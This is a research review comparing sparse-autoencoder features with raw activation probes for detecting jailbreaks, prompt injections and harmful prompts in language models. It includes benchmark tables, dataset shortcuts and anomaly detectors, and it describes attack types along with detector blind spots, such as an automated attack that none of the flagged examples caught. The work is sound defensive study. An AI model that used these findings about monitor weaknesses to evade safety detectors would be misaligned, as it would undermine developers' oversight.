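The result points in the same direction as the other two studies, but it comes from a single-author preprint, and the score of 0.477 is worse than guessing. Such a score can come from chance on a small test set, a pattern that reverses between the training and test data, or a coding error. The gap of 0.39 on Llama 3.1 8B is therefore not a reliable measure of what its SAE loses.

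Rahman also blames the reconstruction objective. One safety-related direction in the activations carries 13% of the variance in the reconstruction, but 58% in the residual x − x̂. We would expect this if the SAE leaves out part of the signal.

Lost information is probably only part of the reason the SAE probes did worse. When Rahman gave probes the SAE features and the raw activations together, they reached 88% to 106% of the raw probe's performance. The combined probes had all the raw probe's information, so where they did worse, the extra features must have made learning harder, probably through overfitting. The same problem could explain part of the SAE probes' deficit.

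### Steering with sparse features

The best evidence in favor of SAEs comes from steering. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* describes a defense called CC-Delta, which edits a model's activations to make jailbreaks less effective. It starts from harmful requests that appear both alone and inside a jailbreak template:

1. Average each feature's strength over the words of the request, first alone and then inside the template.
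2. Keep the features that shift consistently between the two, using a statistical test, and rank them by the size of the shift relative to its spread.
3. While the model runs, move the top features back toward their strengths on the plain request.

The edit is

x′ = x + αD(m ⊙ Δ)

Δ holds the average shift of each feature, m selects the top features, and α sets the strength. The added vector is the same for every token, so a developer can compute it once and then run the model without the SAE.

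The main comparison is with dense mean-shift steering, which adds the average difference between raw activations. The safety scores below run from 0 to 100. For the two steering methods, they come from the settings that gave the highest safety while lowering knowledge, instruction following or fluency by no more than 10 points. The last column shows scores for a filter that checks prompts with OpenAI's Moderation API, a separate classifier.

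| Model | No defense | Dense steering | CC-Delta | Prompt filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 78.9 |

CC-Delta outperforms dense steering on every model, though by only 0.4 points on Gemma 2 9B, where dense steering does better on familiar attacks. Its advantage is clearest on unseen attacks. The researchers selected features using five jailbreak templates, then tested on another template and on attacks that reword the request entirely. They also tested PAIR, in which an attacking model repeatedly revises its prompt based on the target's answers. On Llama, with a permitted loss of 25 points, CC-Delta reached a safety score of 66.7 against PAIR, compared with 18.3 for dense steering.

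CC-Delta makes the same edit on harmful and harmless prompts without classifying them, so these results don't measure detection and the method has no false positive rate. It does, however, lower instruction-following scores by 6.8 to 9.4 points in the settings above. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* found a similar trade-off when strengthening refusal features, which worsened performance even on safe inputs.

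The prompt filter, a detector, scores higher than CC-Delta in every row. But that comparison leaves out the filter's false alarms, because the researchers assigned the filter the undefended model's utility scores. CC-Delta can also reach higher safety than the filter if the developer accepts a larger loss of utility.

It's also doubtful that CC-Delta's features recognize harm. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, repeated the selection on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model the original study didn't use. They measured how far back each selected feature's activity depends on earlier tokens, and found that 21 of the 25 features didn't depend on them at all, because they were active almost exclusively on the first token. A request inside a template no longer comes first, so these features switch off regardless of what the request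 is about.

Lin and colleagues then steered with each group separately and tested the model on the unseen template:

| Steering | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| All 25 features | 88.7% |
| The 21 first-token features | 91.1% |
| The other four features | 50.4% |
| Random direction, same length as for the 21 | 63.0% |
| Random direction, same length as for all 25 | 77.5% |

The first-token features account for the whole improvement, and even a random push of the same size produces much of it. The original results for Llama 3.1 8B hint at the same thing. Most of the top features have nearly identical average strengths on plain requests, between 10.7 and 11.2, and are inactive inside the templates, although their labels range from musicians to cloud computing.

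CC-Delta may still be a useful defense, since steering can work without a feature that represents harm. But an alarm based on these features would mostly detect whether a piece of text comes first in the prompt.

### Raw probes for alarms, SAEs for explanations

A raw probe gives a score but no reason for it. Rahman therefore proposes a two-stage system, InterpGuard, in which a raw probe decides whether to flag a prompt and an SAE then lists the strongest features for each flagged prompt. The probe has an AUROC of 0.957 on held-out jailbreak datasets. For 98% of harmful prompts, at least one of the ten strongest features has a safety-related label.

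The 98% means little without the same figure for harmless prompts that the probe flags by mistake. If safety-related labels are just as common for those prompts, they can't help a reviewer spot false alarms. Labels can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

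A more basic problem is that the strongest features on a prompt may have nothing to do with the alarm. Fortunately, one can check this exactly. If w is the probe's weight vector and dᵢ is the direction of feature i, then, leaving out constants,

w · x = Σᵢ zᵢ (w · dᵢ) + w · (x − x̂)

Each term in the sum except the last is one feature's contribution to the alarm, and the last term is the part the SAE can't explain. In the two-dimensional example, w is (0, 1). For the harmful prompt on topic A, the topic feature contributes 3 × 0 = 0 and the residual contributes 0.2. The whole alarm comes from the residual, but a reviewer shown only the strongest feature would see that the prompt was about topic A and might take that as the reason. A system like InterpGuard should therefore rank features by zᵢ(w · dᵢ) and show the size of the unexplained part.

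SAEs may be more useful before deployment, for finding problems that nobody thought to look for. The question-mark feature in the DeepMind study is one example. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find another in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where the AI text more often ended in a period. They later found the same flaw by running a raw probe over a large corpus and reading the tokens with the highest scores. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say that the SAE was still considerably easier to use, because tools for browsing its features already existed, and that the raw-probe method might miss a flaw that is only the second or third strongest signal.

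Some researchers think probing is the wrong test for SAEs. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argues that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalize better. In his view, these experiments test whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is a separate question from how good the SAE is. He would prefer a test in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may use. That approach could help when the available data doesn't separate the real signal from a misleading one, for example if every harmful example is an instruction and every harmless one is a question.

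Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, using a language model to judge which features were relevant. On two of three shifted tasks, keeping only the most relevant of eight features raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052. Both gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift.

Neel Nanda, who worked on both probing studies, replied to Marks that safety teams need to detect harmful intent, so a gap between SAEs and raw probes counts against SAEs whatever its cause. Nanda's argument is more relevant to a developer choosing a detector, while Marks's objection matters more for deciding whether SAEs deserve further research.

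### Comparing detectors at the same false positive rate

Before deploying an SAE probe, a developer should compare it with an equally tuned raw probe. Both should use the same training prompts and have access to the same tokens, and the developer should try as many layers and settings for one as for the other. If the SAE probe combines information from the whole prompt, the raw probe needs to as well, for instance with the learned token weights above.

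The developer should then set each threshold on a sample of harmless traffic so that both probes flag the same share, say 1%, and confirm that rate on a second sample. This takes many prompts, because a 1% rate produces only three false alarms in 300 harmless prompts. A sample of 10,000 would produce about 100, enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.2 percentage points.

Under the bell-curve assumption, Rahman's raw probe for Gemma 2 2B would catch about 49% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, while the SAE probe would catch about 6%.

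At matched thresholds, the comparison depends on the attacks that only one probe catches. Suppose that, out of 1,000 unseen attacks, the SAE probe catches 30 that the raw probe misses, and the raw probe catches 45 that the SAE probe misses. If the two were equally good, a difference of about √75 ≈ 9 would be typical, so a difference of 15 is only weak evidence for the raw probe. The developer could also test whether using both probes together catches more attacks than using either alone, after raising the thresholds so that together they still flag only 1% of harmless prompts.

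A plain linear probe is the sensible default, but it is worth comparing it with an SAE probe on each new model, since the SAE probe did better in one test on Gemma 3 27B.

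## Eighteen prompt datasets, each held out in turn

That test on Gemma 3 27B comes from *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), which measures how well probes recognize attacks from unfamiliar datasets. Fomin collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts and trained probes on four models from three families. The raw probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, but only 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it. Under the bell-curve assumption, the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate falls from about 92% to 34%.

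About 47% of the prompts are malicious. These include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret, and prompt injections, which are instructions meant to take over a model, often placed in an email or web page the model is reading. Fomin works at Zenity, a security company.

### What a random split rewards

In cross-validation, the researcher divides the prompts at random into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test set. Each dataset therefore supplies prompts for both training and testing.

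This is a problem because a classifier can learn features specific to a dataset as well as the signs of an attack. All 10,114 prompts in Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, are malicious and come with the same system prompt. A classifier that recognizes this system prompt gets every one of them right, whatever the user wrote. Similarly, every prompt in LLMail is an attack in the form of an email with a subject and a body, so a classifier can get them right by recognizing the format.

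Fomin merged the smallest dataset into Mosscap because the two share a system prompt, which leaves 17 datasets to hold out. Six of these are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless. Based on the published counts, a classifier that only recognized which dataset each prompt came from, and scored it by that dataset's share of malicious prompts, would reach about 90% accuracy and an AUROC of about 0.97, even though it couldn't tell an attack from a harmless prompt within any dataset.

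It is also easy to identify which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a classifier to do this, and it was right 96.6% of the time using SAE features and 89.1% using raw activations.

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO) removes this advantage. For each dataset, the researcher trains a classifier on all the others and tests it on the one left out. The classifier can still learn Mosscap's system prompt when Mosscap is in the training data, but that won't help it on the held-out dataset. Machine-learning researchers had already used this approach for other kinds of distribution shift, and Fomin applied it to prompt attacks.

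### The gap on four models

These are the AUROCs for raw probes:

| Model | Cross-validation | LODO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, where a point is 0.01 of AUROC. The scores for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points, so one of that model's figures is probably wrong. The true gaps may be slightly larger than reported, because Fomin chose each model's layer and token by their accuracy under LODO.

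Most of the datasets contain only one class, and AUROC needs both, so Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 classifiers. Pooling can make a classifier look worse than it is. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, showed that leaving out examples of one class leaves a larger share of the other class in the training data, which shifts the scores of the left-out examples toward that other class. On random data, where AUROC should be 0.5, their logistic regressions had an average AUROC of 0.23 when they left out one example at a time.

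Leaving out Mosscap also tilts the training data by lowering the malicious share from 47% to 41%, so the classifier might score Mosscap's attacks too low. But Fomin gave the two classes equal total weight in training, which should remove most of the effect. The drop also appears without pooling. Accuracy on Mosscap was 99.5% when the classifier had trained on other Mosscap prompts and 79.4% when it had not, though the two figures come from different samples.

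The largest drop, from 94.5% to 69.1%, was on the jayavibhav dataset. Half of its prompts are malicious, so recognizing the dataset can't explain the drop. The classifier must have learned patterns that separate the classes only within jayavibhav. Some of these may come from how its creator labeled the prompts. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets*, a guide from another security company, HiddenLayer, lists the dataset under "Use With Caution".

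### SAE and raw probes under LODO

On Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.838 under LODO, compared with 0.912 for the raw probe. This agrees with the earlier comparisons by Smith, Kantamneni and their colleagues. But the raw probe used layer 31, the model's last, while the SAE probe used layer 27, the deepest layer for which Fomin could find a ready-made SAE.

The choice of layer doesn't seem to explain why the SAE probe was less accurate than the raw probe. A raw probe at layer 27 had an overall accuracy of 82.3%, compared with 81.8% at layer 31 and 74.5% for the SAE probe.

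The overall figures hide large differences between datasets. The table gives LODO accuracy on nine of the 17, using a cut-off of 0.5 on the probe's predicted probability:

| Dataset | Contents | Malicious | Raw probe | SAE probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Instructions hidden in emails, tables and code | 95% | 63.1% | 26.1% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 100% | 71.4% | 58.4% |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 100% | 79.4% | 65.2% |
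| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 100% | 42.8% | 36.2% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 100% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| InjecAgent | Injections in the results of tool calls | 100% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and injections | 50% | 69.1% | 76.6% |
| Enron | Ordinary emails | 0% | 82.6% | 85.7% |
| Dolly | Ordinary instructions | 0% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

The raw probe's results vary widely, even between similar datasets. It catches 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It also flags 17.4% of the ordinary emails in Enron but only 0.4% of the instructions in Dolly, so a developer who screens email would see a much higher rate of false alarms than the average across datasets.

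The SAE probe is more accurate than the raw probe on nine of the 17 datasets, mostly by small margins. Its low overall accuracy is largely due to BIPIA, where it catches at most 27% of the attacks. BIPIA supplies a seventh of all the prompts. Without BIPIA, the raw probe's overall lead in accuracy would shrink from 7.3 points to about 2.4.

BIPIA is hard partly because some of its attacks are harmless requests that count as attacks only when they sit inside someone else's email or table. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 released detectors and two general-purpose language models on BIPIA. At a 1% false positive rate, all but two of them caught at most 20% of the injections that ask for an unrelated, harmless task. The raw probe's accuracy on BIPIA also varied a lot by layer. It was 59.9% at layer 27 and 14.2% at layer 25, so the SAE probe's 26.1% could also be very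 different at another layer.

### The SAE probe's win on Gemma

On Gemma 3 27B, the SAE probe had an overall accuracy of 76.2% under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation, compared with 68.3% for the raw probe. Fomin concludes that the raw probe's advantage on Llama doesn't hold for every model.

The result is weaker than it looks because it depends on the cut-off. Gemma's raw probe has a slightly higher AUROC than Llama's (0.920 against 0.912) but a much lower accuracy (68.3% against 81.8%). It ranks prompts well, but 0.5 is a poor cut-off for it. Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.920 allows an accuracy of about 84% at the best cut-off. Fomin gives no AUROC for Gemma's SAE probe, so that probe's advantage may come from a better-placed cut-off rather than better features.

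A cut-off that works for one dataset may fail on another. For the raw probe on Llama, the best cut-off ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA to 0.73 on jayavibhav.

Fomin also tested Llama 3.3 70B, this time with both probes at layer 50. The raw probe scored slightly higher overall, 83.0% against 81.2%, but it caught only 28.7% of the InjecAgent attacks, while the SAE probe caught all of them. On the smallest Qwen, the raw probe caught none of these attacks. A high score on one kind of attack therefore doesn't carry over to another model, even a larger one in the same family.

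### Coefficient retention

To find out which SAE features depend on a particular dataset, Fomin compared their weights in the probe, called coefficients, with and without each dataset. If w_j is the coefficient of feature j when the probe trains on everything, and w_j^(−i) is its coefficient when dataset i is left out, the feature's retention is

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

A retention near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. A retention near 0 means leaving out one particular dataset removes nearly all of that weight, and a negative retention means the coefficient changes sign. Fomin calls a feature a dataset shortcut if its retention is below 0.5.

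One feature on Llama was more active on malicious prompts but had a retention of only 3%, because of jayavibhav. Fomin doesn't list its coefficients, so the numbers here are invented to match:

| Training data | Coefficient | Ratio to the full coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| All datasets | 4.00 | |
| Without Enron | 3.80 | 0.95 |
| Without WildJailbreak | 4.40 | 1.10 |
| Without jayavibhav | 0.12 | 0.03 |

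The minimum is 0.03, so r_j = 0.03. Someone who only checked how often the feature is active on attacks would have trusted it.

Among the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 28% were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, the share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7, a larger difference than the one between the two models. The share also depends on the number of features included. On Llama, with a cut-off of 0.5, it is 25% among the top 20 features and 43% among the top 200.

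A feature can have low retention without being spurious. Mosscap and the small dataset merged into it are the only sources of password-extraction attempts. A feature that recognizes these attempts would lose much of its weight without Mosscap, and Fomin attributes six of Llama's 14 shortcuts to that dataset. The probe can also shift weight from one feature to another that is active on the same prompts, without changing its predictions.

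The share of shortcuts does not reliably predict how well a probe generalizes. Gemma's SAE probe had more shortcuts than Llama's, but only Gemma's beat its raw counterpart. Reading Llama's SAE features at the last token of the prompt, instead of at the end of the user's message, raised the share of shortcuts from 30% to 46%, but it also raised the mean AUROC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.904.

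Fomin does use retention to explain individual alarms. Multiplying each feature's contribution to the score, z_j w_j, by its retention, r_j, moves shortcuts down the ranking. This changed the 20 highest-ranked features for 98.1% of prompts. That shows only that the formula has an effect, and Fomin leaves a study of whether people find the new explanations better to future work.

### Why removing the shortcuts changes so little

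Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts on Llama, and the mean AUROC on the mixed datasets fell from 0.867 to 0.866. On Gemma, removing 22 shortcuts raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points.

Fomin attributes this to redundancy. Suppose three features are active on Mosscap's system prompt, each adding 2 to the score, and a score of 1 is enough to trigger an alarm. Removing one feature leaves a score of 4, so the alarm still goes off. Llama's SAE has 131,072 features, and the 14 that Fomin removed are unlikely to be the only ones that identify which dataset a prompt came from. This is why Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

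A second reason to expect little change is that LODO already removes most of a shortcut's influence on the held-out dataset's score. The feature that depends on jayavibhav has almost no weight in the classifier that Fomin tests on jayavibhav, so removing it can hardly change that result. If shortcuts cause the gap, they do so mainly by inflating the cross-validation score. A more direct test would remove the shortcuts and check whether that score falls.

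Fomin puts more weight on another experiment, which removed the 16 directions in Llama's raw activations that best identify the dataset. Accuracy under LODO fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Fomin concludes that the directions that identify datasets partly overlap with those that identify attacks. But some overlap is almost unavoidable in this benchmark, because 11 of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so anything that tells these datasets apart also helps separate attacks from harmless prompts. Five other standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.4 points.

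Editing the prompts gives better evidence that probes learn superficial patterns. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones, then had GPT-4o make the harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified only 20.6% of the edited AdvBench prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the figure rose to 96.0%. The prompts were harmless both times, so the probe must have reacted to the phrasing.

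### How the choice of datasets affects the result

A LODO score depends on which other datasets remain in training. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on a single harmful dataset, and their probes for Llama 3.1 8B detected between 15% and 42% of AdvBench. Fomin's raw probe, which was trained on many datasets, detected 90.8%. The methods differ in other ways, but the variety of the training data probably explains much of the gap.

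The training data can also contain a dataset similar to the held-out one, which makes the test too easy. For example, accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when Fomin held out both at once. A developer who expects an entirely new kind of attack should therefore hold out whole categories as well as single datasets.

The harmless datasets overlap as well. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, and all of these duplicates were harmless prompts. A held-out harmless dataset can therefore include prompts that the classifier saw in training, so the false positive rates may be too low.

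Liu found the same problem in detectors that developers can download. PIGuard, a text classifier, caught 95.1% of BIPIA's injections at a 1% false positive rate but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. Its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs, though none of the attacks in the test. The form of the input seems to matter more than the attack's wording. PIGuard's training data also included most of InjecAgent's attacks, as short prompts. When Liu placed InjecAgent's attacks in the output of a shopping agent's tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the others.

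LODO does not measure resistance to adaptive attackers, who adjust to a particular detector, so a good score is no guarantee against them.

### Comparison at low false positive rates

Fomin also compared the raw probe on Llama with Prompt Guard 2 and another text classifier from Meta, Llama Guard 3. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold to match the classifier's false positive rate on harmless datasets. The table gives the share of attacks caught:

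| Attacks | Prompt Guard 2 (0.4%) | Raw probe (0.4%) | Llama Guard 3 (3.0%) | Raw probe (3.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% |
| Injections in outside text | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Extraction | 100.0% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% |

Fomin claims in the introduction that the probe catches more indirect injections than either of Meta's classifiers at matched false positive rates. This is true for Llama Guard 3, but Prompt Guard 2 catches nearly twice as many as the probe. The comparison may favor the classifiers, since Meta could have trained them on some of these datasets, while the probe was always tested on a dataset left out of its training.

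The study also leaves Prompt Guard 2 out of the InjecAgent tests because the classifier can't take tool descriptions as input. Liu instead gave it the tools' output as text, and the larger version caught 69.4% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% false positive rate.

A follow-up, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), reports results for each dataset at a 1% false positive rate. It compares the attacks in nine held-out datasets with one shared pool of harmless prompts, which avoids the problem of datasets with only one class. The raw probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an average AUROC of 0.898 and caught 31% of attacks on average, close to the 30% that the bell-curve assumption predicts. The share caught in each dataset ranged from 4.9% on Mosscap to 77.7% on AdvBench.

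David and Fomin then followed the user's message with a short instruction asking Llama to classify the input as malicious or benign, and read the activation at the end of that instruction. The average share of attacks caught rose to about 50%. It rose by 24 points on Gemma 4 12B but by fewer than five on Qwen 3.5 9B. They tested only raw probes, so it's unknown whether SAE probes would gain as much.

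### Holding out datasets before deployment

LODO is fast for linear probes. Fomin reports that training without one dataset takes minutes, so a developer can repeat it for every dataset and for both kinds of probe. The developer must choose the layer, token and threshold without looking at the held-out dataset, since the prompts a deployed detector will receive won't be available when making those choices. *Gate AI* (2026) describes an evaluation that applies one threshold to all 16 of its benchmarks and runs LODO alongside cross-validation.

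The results should include the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless prompts flagged for each dataset, because the average depends mostly on the largest datasets. The developer's own traffic should be one of the held-out datasets.

It also helps to calculate the AUROC a detector could get using only the source of each prompt. Here it was about 0.97. If the figure is that high, the developer should add harmless prompts from the same sources as the attacks, such as ordinary emails in LLMail's format or innocent questions under Mosscap's system prompt.

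## One detection recipe refitted on six model families

Fomin ran the same procedure on four models and got a different result on each. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, a team at ETH Zürich found similar variation in anomaly detection. They fitted a detector, FreqMask-KM, to six chat models using only safe examples, and its AUROC ranged from 0.762 on Qwen2 1.5B to 0.937 on Llama 3 8B. The recipe works on several models, but the best settings differ between them, and the team needed labeled unsafe examples to find those settings.

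"Transfer" can mean at least three things for an SAE detector:

- running an SAE trained on one model on the activations of another
- fitting the same recipe from scratch on another model
- keeping a fitted detector after someone fine-tunes, quantizes (stores the weights at lower precision) or updates its model

Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others. The ETH study tests only refitting.

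### How FreqMask-KM works

The team had each model answer safe prompts, such as math problems, coding tasks and ordinary instructions, and recorded the activation at the last token of each answer. The safe data also included harmless examples from safety datasets and the model's own refusals of attacks. This gave about 206,000 activations per model, and the team trained an SAE with 16,384 features on them. Because the detector reads the end of the answer, it can stop an answer from reaching the user, but it can't flag a prompt before the model responds.

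FreqMask-KM has four steps:

1. Encode each safe activation as a feature vector z.
2. Sort the vectors into 50 to 200 clusters with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest cluster center and moves each center to the mean of its vectors, repeatedly.
3. Count how often each feature is active in the safe data and keep the most frequent ones, between 25 and 400 depending on the model.
4. For a new input, find the nearest center μ and add up the differences over the kept features. Flag the input if the sum is above a threshold.

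The score is

s(x) = Σ |zⱼ − μⱼ|, summed over the kept features j

For example, suppose the detector keeps the first two of three features. One cluster is centered at (4, 1, 0) and another at (0, 3, 0.2). An input with features (6, 1.5, 2) is closer to the first center, so its score is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The third feature adds nothing to the score, even though it is active in this input and never active in that cluster.

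The energy score of Suresh and colleagues gives rare features the most weight, whereas FreqMask-KM keeps only common ones. Safe and unsafe inputs in the same cluster activate nearly the same common features and differ mainly in how strongly they activate them. This doesn't refute the idea that unusual inputs activate extra features, since the comparison leaves out rare ones. But scoring all the features instead raised AUROC by at most 0.014 on any model, and lowered it by 0.119 on GPT-oss 20B and 0.090 on Gemma 4 26B.

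The team's other detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, uses the same kind of clusters but learns a separate set of features for each. It then trains small additional matrices that adjust the SAE to that cluster, and uses the reconstruction error as its score.

### Results on the six models

The AUROCs are averages over three sets of unsafe test examples, which came from BeaverTails, ToxiGen (a dataset of toxic text), and HarmBench attacks. The Gaussian mixture and the Mahalanobis distance don't use an SAE. The mixture models the safe activations as several overlapping bell curves.

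| Model | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Mahalanobis distance | Gaussian mixture | Linear probe (trained on unsafe examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.780 | 0.982 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.990 |
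| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.861 | 0.983 |

No anomaly detector is best on every model. Averaged over the five larger models, LearnedMask-LoRA has an AUROC of 0.909, FreqMask-KM 0.904, the Gaussian mixture 0.903 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.893. The SAE therefore adds very little on average, though it makes a clear difference on some models.

The team attributes its results to local sparsity, meaning similar inputs share a small set of active features. But FreqMask-KM uses one set of features for all clusters, and a version that picked the most frequent features separately for each cluster averaged only 0.790. LearnedMask-LoRA does well with separate sets, so the idea may still be right, but the evidence is mixed.

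Detection rates at a usable threshold can also differ widely in ways AUROC doesn't show. At a 5% false positive rate, FreqMask-KM catches 67.5% of unsafe examples on Ministral but only 45.7% on Llama, where its AUROC is higher. Under the bell-curve assumption, it would catch about 70% on Llama, so a developer should measure this rate directly. The linear probe catches 90.5% on Llama.

That probe uses SAE features. The appendix also reports a raw probe, which has a lower AUROC on five models and the same AUROC on Llama. This seems to contradict the earlier comparisons, in which raw probes usually did better. But the SAE probe includes a constant term, and without that term it does worse than the raw probe on all six models. The appendix doesn't specify whether the raw probe has a constant term, so the comparison may be unfair.

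The probe also has an advantage because it was trained on the kinds of harm that appear in the test. An anomaly detector is supposed to help with harm that nobody has labeled yet. In one small experiment, the ETH team ran an automated attack on 50 harmful requests. It succeeded on 49 of them with Llama 3 8B and 47 with Qwen2 1.5B, and FreqMask-KM flagged none. The team says it doesn't claim robustness to attackers who adapt to the detector. But this attack targeted only the model's tendency to refuse, so the result also raises doubts about whether the detector can catch new attacks that aren't designed to evade it.

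### Settings that do not carry over

The team used AUROC to choose the number of clusters and which features to keep. Calculating AUROC requires unsafe examples, and the team describes no separate data for making these choices, so the reported figures are probably optimistic.

A developer without unsafe examples might copy the settings from another model. The ETH team's appendix shows what would happen with Llama's settings, 100 clusters and 400 features:

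| Model | Chosen settings (clusters, features) | AUROC with chosen settings | AUROC with Llama's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 200, 100 | 0.762 | 0.736 |
| Ministral 8B | 50, 200 | 0.914 | 0.817 |
| Qwen3 8B | 100, 400 | 0.915 | 0.915 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 50, 50 | 0.900 | 0.748 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 50, 25 | 0.856 | 0.684 |

Llama's settings work on Qwen3 but not on Ministral, which is the same size. Ministral is especially sensitive to the number of clusters. With 200 features, its AUROC is 0.914 for 50 clusters but only 0.767 for 25 and 0.768 for 100, and the team has no explanation for this.

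The choice of layer matters as much. On HarmBench attacks, FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 0.956 at Llama's layer 25 and 0.799 at layer 24. The team says it picked layers by depth, without looking at AUROC, but it picked the other settings at layer 25 and reused them elsewhere, which favors layer 25. On Gemma, the AUROC was 0.828 at the layer used in the main results and 0.963 at layer 12.

Changing the SAE's sparsity penalty had a less predictable effect. On Llama, a thousandfold increase in the penalty cut L0 from 66 to 9, while AUROC moved between 0.858 and 0.936 with no steady trend. Retraining an SAE for the same model can also break the detector. On Gemma, training the SAE for 20 passes through the data instead of 10 raised L0 from 54 to 81 and lowered AUROC from 0.856 to 0.627.

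Thresholds can't move between models at all. The score that gives a 5% false positive rate is 18.9 on Gemma and 2,094 on GPT-oss.

### What 1% of the labels buys

The team then made the test harder by adding harmless text from two new sources. Without any adjustment, FreqMask-KM's AUROC ranged from 0.265 to 0.750. On three models it was below 0.5, so the detector ranked harmless examples above unsafe ones more often than not.

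To correct this, the team used a few labeled examples to rescale the score in each cluster c:

g(x) = a_c s(x) + b_c

Logistic regression sets a_c and b_c. In clusters with few labels, both parameters stay close to the values fitted on all clusters together. A negative a_c reverses the score, which helps in clusters where unsafe examples lie closer to the center than safe ones. The correction works because unsafe examples and new harmless examples tend to fall into different clusters.

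With labels for 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones, AUROC rose to 0.962 to 0.986 for FreqMask-KM and 0.976 to 0.990 for LearnedMask-LoRA. But 1% meant roughly 3,100 of the 314,000 or so unsafe examples per model, plus about 540 harmless ones. With around ten of each, FreqMask-KM still reached 0.730 to 0.892.

The labeled examples came from the same sources as the test examples, so the correction adapts the detector to kinds of text the developer already knows about. An unfamiliar source could cause the same problem.

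### Sparsity and depth in four model families

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) uses SAEs as a defense rather than a detector. It inserts ready-made SAEs into Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, so that each model continues its computation from the reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x. Across six models, the median success rates of two automated attack methods fell from 55.0% to 19.05% and from 19.35% to 9.7%, even though the attacker optimized against the modified models.

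They also tested how protection depends on the SAE, using attacks built for the original models. Without an SAE, 77.3% of these attacks succeeded on Gemma 2 9B. With an SAE at layer 20, the success rate rose with L0 (the number of active features), from 0.9% at an L0 of 11 to 14.4% at 68 and 21.2% at 310. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose much less, from 0.5% at an L0 of 32 to 2.3% at 256.

In both models, attacks also succeeded more often when the SAE was at a deeper layer. On Gemma, 0.9% of attacks succeeded with the SAE at layer 5, 13.9% at layer 20 and 51.4% at layer 35. On Llama, the rate stayed below 1% up to layer 19 and was 6% to 7% at the two deeper layers tested.

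The SAE placements that protect best against attacks can also make a model comply with plain harmful requests that include no attack. Gemma complied with 12.2% of these requests when the SAE was at layer 5, and Llama complied with 23.9% when an SAE was at layer 27. Saiyed and colleagues recommend middle layers as a compromise.

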